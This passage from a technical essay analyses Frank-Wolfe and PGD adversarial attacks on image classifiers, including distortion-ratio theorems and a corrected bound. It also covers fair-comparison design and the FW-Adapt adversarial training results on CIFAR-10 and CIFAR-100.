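Their Theorem 1 connects the ratio to changes in the gradient's signs. The perturbation is a weighted sum of the oracle's answers, so write it as δ_K = ε Σ α_l s_l, where s_l is the sign vector in step l, pointing in the direction that lowers f, and the weights α_l add up to 1. If no gradient entry is exactly zero, every s_l has squared length d. Squaring the sum gives

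$$\frac{\|\delta_K\|_2^2}{\varepsilon^2 d} = \sum_l\alpha_l^2 + 2\sum_{l<j}\alpha_l\alpha_j\cos\beta_{lj},$$

where β_lj is the angle between s_l and s_j. Because the weights add up to 1, so do all the products α_lα_j, counting both orders. The right-hand side is therefore 1 minus whatever is lost when the cosines fall below 1. Each cosine equals 1 − 2n_lj/d, where n_lj is the number of pixel values whose sign differs between steps l and j, so

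$$\frac{\|\delta_K\|_2}{\varepsilon\sqrt d}=\sqrt{1-\frac4d\sum_{l<j}\alpha_l\alpha_j\,n_{lj}}.$$

In the earlier example with two pixel values, the sign vectors were (+, +), (+, −) and (+, −), with weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The first vector differs from each of the others in one place, so the formula gives √(1 − 0.278), or 0.85. Measuring the length of the final perturbation, (1, −2/3), gives the same result.

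Tsiligkaridis and Roberts sum up the theorem as an equivalence between high distortion and low gradient variation "throughout the attack path". That is true when the ratio is exactly 1, but otherwise the ratio depends heavily on how the steps are weighted. They tuned the schedule constant c to 2 for adversarial training, which gives the first of 20 answers a weight of only 1/210. If every sign reversed after the first step and then stayed fixed, the ratio would still be 0.99, whereas a reversal after 14 steps would return a pixel to exactly its starting value. A high ratio therefore mainly shows that the later gradients agree in sign.

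This relation does not hold for sign-step PGD. With a large enough step, clipping puts every pixel value at one limit or the other, so the ratio is 1 no matter how often the signs change. Theorem 1 also assumes that the attack does not clip to the pixel range, because that clipping would stop a nearly white pixel value from increasing by the full ε.

Why would robust models produce fewer sign changes? Tsiligkaridis and Roberts point to earlier findings that adversarial training smooths the loss, and for ℓ2 attacks they make the connection precise. Suppose the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, and let m_lj be the length of the shorter of the two gradients in steps l and j. Then

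$$1-\frac{\|\delta_K\|_2^2}{\varepsilon^2}\le L^2\sum_{l<j}\alpha_l\alpha_j\left(\frac{\|\delta_l-\delta_j\|_2}{m_{lj}}\right)^2.$$

If L is small compared with the gradient's length, the gradient's direction can change only a little, and answers that point the same way add up to a long perturbation. This argument doesn't carry over to ℓ∞, because a gradient entry close to zero can change sign after a tiny change in the image, even on a very smooth loss. But such a sign change has little effect on the loss, so an ℓ∞ ratio somewhat below 1 need not mean that the attack is performing poorly.

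If the signs hardly change, Frank-Wolfe and PGD move toward nearly the same corner of the ball, which leaves little room for them to find different errors on robust models. Their paths probably differ more on standard models, where the ratio is lower, but both attacks fool those models on almost every image anyway.

### How much could more steps still change?

Theorem 2 turns the ratio into a claim about efficiency. It assumes that the ratio after K steps is at least √(1−η), and it concludes that the final perturbation is close to the one after a single step, which is the FGSM perturbation if the first step has full length:

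$$\frac{\|\delta_K-\delta_1\|_2}{\varepsilon\sqrt d}\le\sqrt{(K-1)\,\eta}.$$

If the ratio is 0.95 after 20 steps, then η is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, and the bound is √(19 × 0.0975), or about 1.36. Two perturbations in the ball are at most 2 apart in these units, the distance between opposite corners, so the theorem excludes only about a third of the possible range.

With equal weights (c = 1), the ratio alone gives no tighter bound. If the first gradient has the wrong sign for 51% of the pixel values and all later gradients agree with each other, the ratio is 0.95 and the distance is 1.36.

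The published bound is wrong for c = 2. Suppose K = 2 and every sign reverses after the first step. The weights are 1/3 and 2/3, so the perturbation moves from s_0 to −s_0/3, a distance of 4/3. The ratio is 1/3 and η is 8/9, so the bound is √(8/9), or 0.94, which is less than the actual distance. The step in the proof that produces √(K−1) holds only for equal weights.

A short argument gives a bound that works for every schedule and every intermediate step k. Measure lengths in units of ε√d, so that no perturbation is longer than 1. Let A be the combined weight of the first k answers in the final average, and let w be the average of the remaining ones. Then δ_K = Aδ_k + (1−A)w, and expanding the square gives

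$$\|\delta_K\|^2=A\|\delta_k\|^2+(1-A)\|w\|^2-A(1-A)\|w-\delta_k\|^2.$$

The left side is at least 1 − η, and the first two terms on the right add up to at most 1. The distance between w and δ_k is therefore at most √(η/(A(1−A))). Since δ_K − δ_k equals (1−A)(w − δ_k),

$$\|\delta_K-\delta_k\|\le\sqrt{\frac{1-A}{A}\,\eta}.$$

With equal weights and k = 1, this is Theorem 2. For a 20-step attack with a ratio of 0.95, it gives the following limits.

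| Perturbation after | Distance to the final one, c = 1 | Distance to the final one, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | at most 1.36 | no limit (4.51) |
| 5 steps | at most 0.54 | at most 1.13 |
| 10 steps | at most 0.31 | at most 0.52 |
| 15 steps | at most 0.18 | at most 0.27 |

The published theorem has a separate constant for k above 1, which is valid but much looser. For c = 2 and ten steps, it gives a bound of 6.0, which is too large to constrain anything.

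Even a distance of 0.52 corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 0.9 on CIFAR-10, where the usual ℓ2 threat set has a radius of 0.5. Steps 11 to 20 could therefore move the image further than that threat set allows for an entire attack.

When there are few sign changes, extra steps have less to correct. Results for PGD fit this explanation. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 that Tsiligkaridis and Roberts had trained against PGD, accuracy was 47.75% under 20 steps of PGD, 47.35% under 40 and 47.21% under 100. Going from 20 to 100 steps fooled the network on about 54 more images out of 10,000.

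But a stable path can still lead to the wrong corner. Take a single pixel value with ε = 1 and

$$f(\delta)=-0.1\,\delta-\delta^2+0.2\,\delta^3.$$

Following the gradient from δ = 0 increases δ all the way to 1, so the signs never change and the distortion ratio is 1. The loss is −0.9 there and −1.1 at δ = −1, where the lower loss is better for the attacker. Neither Frank-Wolfe nor PGD will reach δ = −1 from 0 with ordinary step sizes, but both would reach it from a start just below −0.05. On a model with this kind of loss, more starting points would find more errors, but switching between Frank-Wolfe and PGD would not.

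### Direct comparisons on robust models

A direct test would run Frank-Wolfe and PGD on the same robust models and record, for each image, which attack changes the label. None of the published comparisons described here reports these per-image results.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts come close to testing this by running Frank-Wolfe on robust networks, but they use those attacks to measure distortion and mainly use PGD and black-box attacks to measure robust accuracy. Sriramanan and colleagues compared the Frank-Wolfe and PGD update rules on defended models, but their result is about overall accuracy. The December 2025 comparison by Korotkova and Katrutsa includes no robust models, and Kazemi and colleagues gave the two attacks different threat sets.

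The large benchmarks don't show whether Frank-Wolfe attacks find errors on robust models that PGD misses. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) uses FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and five attacks that transfer from one model to another, but no Frank-Wolfe method. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark for gradient-based attacks, would be a natural place to test this.

The difference in a model's accuracy under two attacks gives a minimum for the number of images on which only the stronger attack succeeds. In Korotkova and Katrutsa's ResNet-56 tests at the larger radius, ten Frank-Wolfe steps caused 211 more errors than ten PGD steps, so Frank-Wolfe succeeded on at least 211 images where PGD failed. The difference does not give a maximum, or show on how many images only the weaker attack succeeds.

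Tsiligkaridis and Roberts compared PGD with Square Attack, the query-only method from AutoAttack, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and the PGD-trained network. PGD with 100 steps was stronger overall, reducing accuracy to 49.1%, compared with 52.2% for Square Attack. Yet Square Attack found the stronger perturbation on 65 of the images, as measured by the classification margin, which compares the probabilities of the correct label and the most probable wrong label. These 65 are not necessarily extra errors, because both attacks may have changed the label, or neither. Still, if a weaker attack that uses no gradients can beat PGD on some images, Frank-Wolfe might too, even with a worse overall score.

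On ImageNet, according to Doldo and colleagues, fixed-step PGD typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy measured with RobustBench's ensemble of attacks. A Frank-Wolfe attack as strong as the ensemble would therefore find errors that PGD misses on roughly one image in a hundred. A stronger attack could find more, since Pan and colleagues found errors that AutoAttack had missed. But their attack is built on PGD, so their result doesn't show that finding such errors requires Frank-Wolfe.

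### What a fair test would look like

Frank-Wolfe and PGD should use the same threat set, including the pixel range, and the same loss. Running the test once with cross-entropy and once with a loss unaffected by the scale of the model's outputs would show whether any advantage depends on the loss.

Each attack should also get the same number of gradients per image, say ten starting points with 100 gradients each, and stop as soon as the label changes. Any extra forward passes an attack uses to choose its step size should count too. When PGD detects a loop, it should be allowed to use its remaining gradients on a new starting point.

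With the step-size schedule 2/(k+2), the starting point affects a Frank-Wolfe attack only through the signs of the first gradient. On a robust model, those signs may be nearly the same for every start, so ten restarts could find little more than one would. A schedule such as 2/(k+4), whose first step is 1/2, would keep part of each starting point for longer.

Step sizes should be tuned on separate images, with the same number of settings tried for each attack. PGD's settings should include step sizes that shrink over time, since Frank-Wolfe's steps shrink and could otherwise give it an advantage for that reason alone. Both attacks should be run with and without momentum, to separate the effect of Frank-Wolfe's averaging from the effect of reusing old gradients.

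For each model, the comparison would count the images on which both attacks succeed, only Frank-Wolfe succeeds, only PGD succeeds, and neither succeeds. If the attacks are equally strong, the Frank-Wolfe-only and PGD-only counts should be about equal. A split of 20 to 10 would not be convincing evidence that one attack is stronger, because 30 flips of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about one time in ten.

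The test also needs a second PGD run as a control. Repeating any randomly started attack with different starts will fool the model on a few new images, so some images will appear in the "only Frank-Wolfe" count by luck. The test should take the images that survive the first PGD run and attack them again, once with Frank-Wolfe and once with PGD from new starting points. Frank-Wolfe finds errors that PGD misses, in any useful sense, only if it succeeds on more of these images than the second PGD run does.

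The models should include several adversarially trained networks from RobustBench and some defences that appear robust only because of gradient masking, meaning that their gradients mislead the attack without making the model more robust. The results for the two groups should be kept separate because, on a masked model, a long Frank-Wolfe step could jump out of a region with useless gradients, as in the example with the hump at −3. That would help expose a weak defence, but it would not show that Frank-Wolfe finds more errors on truly robust models.

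## Does it make adversarial training faster?

Replacing PGD with Frank-Wolfe does not by itself speed up adversarial training, because each step of either attack needs one gradient. Training gets faster only if the attack can take fewer steps without making the model less robust. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts therefore use a two-step Frank-Wolfe attack to decide how many attack steps to use in each epoch (one pass through the training data).

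### Where the training time goes

Standard training makes one forward and one backward pass per batch of images. A K-step attack adds K more. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts trained CIFAR-10 networks for 30 epochs, which took 15.3 minutes with two PGD steps, 28.3 with five and 49.8 with ten. These times lie almost exactly on a straight line:

$$\text{minutes}\approx 6.7+4.3K.$$

With ten steps, the attack takes up about 87% of the training time. Using ten steps instead of five did not improve robustness at ε = 8/255, where the AutoAttack accuracy was 45.46% with five steps and 45.38% with ten.

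A single FGSM step takes the least computation of any attack. The formula predicts 11.0 minutes for training with it, and FGSM training with a random starting point took 11.1 minutes. But single-step training has a serious weakness.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A model trained on one-step attacks can suddenly lose its resistance to multi-step ones, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. According to *SORA* (2026), accuracy under PGD drops to 0% within a few epochs while accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly, so the model would seem to be improving if it were tested only with FGSM during training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes this collapse from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually.

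FGSM training shows the model only one perturbation of each image, at the full distance ε. The model can lower its training loss by making that one perturbation harmless, without becoming robust in the rest of the threat set. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an early sign of this. Shortly before robustness collapses, a few FGSM examples begin to lower the training loss instead of raising it.

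In such an example, the gradient must change a great deal between the original image and the FGSM point. FGSM starts in a direction that raises the loss, so if the loss is lower at the FGSM point than at the original image, then somewhere between them the pixel values whose gradient signs have reversed must account for more than half of the gradient's total magnitude.

### What two Frank-Wolfe steps reveal

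A two-step Frank-Wolfe attack compares the gradient signs at both ends of this path. Its first step has full length and lands on the FGSM point, and its second gradient comes from there. The two sign vectors have weights 1 − γ₁ and γ₁ in the final perturbation. If k of the d values change sign, the earlier formula for the distortion ratio therefore reduces to

$$\frac{\|\delta_2\|_2}{\varepsilon\sqrt d}=\sqrt{1-\frac{4k}{d}\,\gamma_1(1-\gamma_1)}.$$

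The schedule 2/(k+2) gives γ₁ = 2/3, so the ratio is 0.95 when 10% of the signs change and 0.86 when 30% do. In Tsiligkaridis and Roberts's experiments, more than 30% of the signs always changed for models that had undergone catastrophic overfitting, while as few as 10% changed for more robust models.

The distortion ratio dropped even though the two-step attack fooled the overfitted model only 16% of the time, a success rate that would have made the model seem robust. The ratio reveals the overfitting because it measures how the gradient behaves, whether or not the label changes.

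Another warning sign is gradient alignment, the agreement between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point. The GradAlign method penalizes disagreement between the two. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts compared gradient alignment with the distortion ratio on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images and found that both separated overfitted models from the others. They thought gradient alignment might be slightly clearer. The distortion ratio shifted more gradually during the collapse.

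### Adapting the number of steps

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts built their training method, FW-AT-Adapt or FW-Adapt for short, around this measurement. Each epoch goes as follows.

1. Attack the first few batches with two Frank-Wolfe steps, and train on the results as usual.
2. Average the distortion ratios over these batches and compare the average with a threshold r.
3. If the average is above r, use half as many steps as in the previous epoch, rounded down but never below one. Otherwise, use two more, up to a maximum.
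4. Attack the remaining batches with that number of steps.

For example, after an epoch with six steps, the next uses three or eight. The experiments used a maximum of 15 steps, and the method takes three epochs to fall from 15 steps to one but seven to climb back.

The step rule relies on the earlier argument that extra steps matter little when the ratio is high. Theorem 3 extends it to the weights. Write G(K) for the average weight gradient over a batch attacked with K steps, and G(j) for the same average with fewer steps, j. If the K-step perturbations have an average distortion ratio of at least √(1−η), then

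$$\|G(K)-G(j)\|_2\le L\,C\sqrt{\eta}\;\varepsilon\sqrt d.$$

C depends on the step-size schedule and the two step counts. L comes from the smoothness assumption that moving the perturbation by some distance changes the weight gradient by at most L times that distance. The convergence guarantees relied on a different assumption, about the gradient with respect to the image, but the kinks in a ReLU network can violate both.

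The bound is loose. For a comparison of ten steps with two under the schedule 2/(k+2), C is about 14.6. At a ratio of 0.95, C√η is about 4.6, but any two perturbations in the ball are at most 2 apart in units of ε√d, so smoothness alone would give a stronger bound. The distance bound derived earlier for any schedule reduces 4.6 to 1.3, which excludes some possibilities, but not many.

The theorem requires a high ratio after all K steps, but the algorithm measures it after only two, and the first two gradients can be similar even if later ones diverge. The bound also compares single updates from the same weights, and small differences could build up over thousands of updates. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the step rule preserves robustness.

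### Results at the usual radius

All the networks in the comparison began with weights from standard training. The step counts for FW-Adapt below are estimates from the straight-line formula.

| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Average attack steps | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD(10) | 10 | 82.31% | 45.38% | 49.8 min |
| PGD(5) | 5 | 82.46% | 45.46% | 28.3 min |
| PGD(2) | 2 | 83.42% | 44.12% | 15.3 min |
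| FGSM, random start | 1 | 78.38% | 35.97% | 11.1 min |
| FW-Adapt, r = 0.865 | about 1.1 | 83.31% | 41.80% | 11.5 min |
| FW-Adapt, r = 0.900 | about 2.4 | 82.34% | 45.09% | 16.9 min |

With r = 0.900, FW-Adapt came within 0.3 percentage points of PGD(10)'s accuracy in about a third of the time. But PGD(2) was even faster, and its accuracy was only about one point lower than FW-Adapt's (roughly 97 images out of 10,000). Part of that difference may be due to chance, since the table gives one result per setting and no measure of variation between training runs.

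On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, even this small advantage disappears. PGD(2) reached an AutoAttack accuracy of 21.99% in 15.3 minutes, and FW-Adapt reached 21.64% in 15.1 minutes. PGD(10) reached 23.10% but took 49.8 minutes.

FW-Adapt looks better when compared with single-step training methods. With r = 0.865, it took 0.4 minutes longer than randomly started FGSM on CIFAR-10 and was 5.8 points more accurate under AutoAttack. GradAlign took 31.8 minutes and reached 36.42%, although it had to use a lower initial learning rate than the other methods. Free-AT, which *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes as an attempt to imitate PGD's iterations with a single backward pass, reached 40.97% in 27.0 minutes.

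None of these single-step baselines collapsed to 0% at this radius, so avoiding catastrophic overfitting does not fully explain FW-Adapt's lead. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts likewise conclude that single-step training has disadvantages besides catastrophic overfitting.

The reported times leave out the standard training that produced the initial weights. For CIFAR-100, the code that Tsiligkaridis and Roberts released sets this training to 160 epochs. If each of these epochs takes as long as an adversarial training epoch minus its attacks, the standard training adds about 36 minutes. For someone without a pretrained network, FW-Adapt would then be about 1.7 times as fast as PGD(10), instead of 3.3 times.

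### A larger radius

At ε = 16/255, two PGD steps are no longer enough. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy was 16.49% with two steps, 22.27% with five and 22.62% with ten. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, with 7.14%, 10.88% and 11.30%. A method that chooses its own step count could therefore help more at this ε than at smaller ones.

FW-Adapt with r = 0.887 had 29.57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step PGD attack, and apparently took 22.4 minutes to train. Under the same attack, models trained with PGD scored 24.76% with two steps, 30.58% with five and 31.29% with ten. FW-Adapt came close to PGD(5) in about four fifths of the time. But its clean accuracy, 58.46%, was the lowest of the four, compared with 61.72% for PGD(5) and 63.21% for PGD(2).

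The comparison still lacks results for PGD with three or four steps, which would take about 20 and 24 minutes according to the formula. Interpolating linearly between the results for two and five steps gives 28.0% at 22.4 minutes, 1.6 points less than FW-Adapt. The real PGD results could well be higher, since going from five steps to ten helped so little. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts did train with PGD(3) and report that FW-Adapt had the better overall trade-off between AutoAttack accuracy and time, but they leave PGD(3) out of their table of scores.

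At this radius, single-step training did much worse than FW-Adapt. GradAlign scored 22.72% under 50-step PGD after 31.6 minutes of training. Free-AT, in its fastest setting, scored 5.00%, which is close to collapse.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also tested two datasets with larger images at ε = 8/255. FW-Adapt had almost uniformly better trade-offs on skin-lesion photographs, but only a slight advantage on images of ten dog breeds. Each test used only about 1,000 images and attacked them with 50-step PGD, not AutoAttack, which checks for gradient masking.

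### Does the gain come from Frank-Wolfe?

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts tested the solver separately by training with fixed numbers of Frank-Wolfe or PGD steps, from one to ten, and averaging three runs. The two solvers were about equal in robustness and training time. The ten-step advantage that Sriramanan and colleagues found for Frank-Wolfe does not seem to produce more robust models in these tests.

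Most of the time saved comes from taking fewer steps. On CIFAR-10 at the usual radius, switching from PGD(10) to PGD(2) saves 34.5 minutes, slightly more than FW-Adapt's 32.9. Adapting the step count may explain why FW-Adapt has an extra point of AutoAttack accuracy over PGD(2). It is also the most plausible reason for FW-Adapt's large lead over FGSM, because a one-step Frank-Wolfe attack is the same as FGSM.

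Frank-Wolfe supplies the signal that controls the step count, but other attacks could use it too. The two-step ratio depends only on the fraction of gradient signs that differ between the original image and the FGSM point. A PGD training program could compute those two gradients, count the sign changes and apply the same rule. Testing this version would show whether FW-Adapt needs Frank-Wolfe.

A second control would increase the number of steps on a fixed schedule, without measuring anything. Over five runs, the best thresholds were about 0.90 at ε = 8/255 and 0.88 at 16/255. With these thresholds, FW-Adapt started with few steps and added a few later. Higher thresholds steadily raised the number of steps toward 15. A fixed schedule that imitated the best runs might do just as well, but someone would first have to find it.

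### The Frank-Wolfe gap as a measure of training attacks

*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) keeps PGD as the attack but uses the Frank-Wolfe gap at the final perturbation to measure how well PGD has solved the inner problem for each image. A smaller gap means a better solution.

They sorted ten-step PGD examples for a robust CIFAR-10 network into 20 groups by gap. Groups with smaller gaps had higher average losses and lower accuracy. The gap also helped explain which step sizes worked best in training. The most robust networks had trained on examples whose gaps clustered near zero, while losses were distributed almost identically for all step sizes.

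Strong attacks were less useful early in training. Replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs made the final network more robust. Wang and colleagues therefore developed dynamic training, which stops the attack on each image once its gap falls below a threshold. For CIFAR-10, PGD runs for at most ten steps, and the threshold falls linearly from 0.5 at the start of training to zero at epoch 100.

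| CIFAR-10 WideResNet | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | ℓ∞ CW attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Gradually more PGD steps | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Dynamic training | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

Dynamic training did better than a method that gradually increases the number of PGD steps, which is some evidence that measuring the attack works better than following a fixed schedule. It beat standard PGD training by 2.9 points under PGD but only about half a point under the CW attack. These tests predate AutoAttack. Dynamic training was designed more for robustness than speed, and stopping one image early saves little time if the rest of its batch still needs more steps.

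Unlike the distortion ratio, the gap depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies the gap by ten without making the perturbation better or worse. Wang and colleagues found smaller gaps early in training and took this to mean that PGD solves the problem more easily then, but smaller gradients could produce the same pattern. Dividing the gap by ε‖∇f‖₁ would remove the effect of scale. The result would be 1 at the original image and 0 at a corner where every component of the perturbation has the same sign as the gradient.

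Their convergence theorem for dynamic training includes an error term proportional to the largest gap allowed, so solving the inner problem more accurately tightens the guarantee. But the proof assumes that the training loss is strongly concave within each image's threat set, which would leave only one maximum. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the many separate maxima that Mądry and colleagues found by restarting PGD.

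### Newer fast training methods

Several newer methods try to make single-step training reliable, which would remove much of the need for FW-Adapt. *Make Some Noise* (2022) notes that randomly started FGSM still suffers catastrophic overfitting at larger radii, and that GradAlign avoids this only by using a second derivative that takes a lot of computation. Its method, N-FGSM, starts from stronger noise and does not clip the perturbation back to the ball around the original image. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* penalizes the FGSM examples that lower the loss, and reports that this eliminates catastrophic overfitting with negligible extra computation.

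*SORA* (2025) describes a method that sets the step size for each image according to how closely the image's starting noise matches the direction of the gradient. FW-Adapt also uses directional agreement to control the attack, but this method adjusts to individual images and takes only one step.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts did not compare FW-Adapt with any of these methods. In their setup, a single-step method with negligible overhead would take about 11 minutes, two thirds of the time FW-Adapt took to reach its best CIFAR-10 result. To match that result, the method would need an AutoAttack accuracy of about 45%. Scores from different papers don't show whether any method would achieve this, because the network, number of epochs and initial weights all affect the results. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) proposes a common framework for such comparisons.

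The initial weights may matter particularly for single-step training. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025) found that FGSM is much more stable when fine-tuning a pretrained model for a new task than when training from scratch. FW-Adapt's experiments also started from pretrained networks, but those networks had learned the same task without adversarial training, so the finding may not carry over. Training FW-Adapt and the newer single-step methods from scratch would show whether adapting the step count helps more without pretraining.
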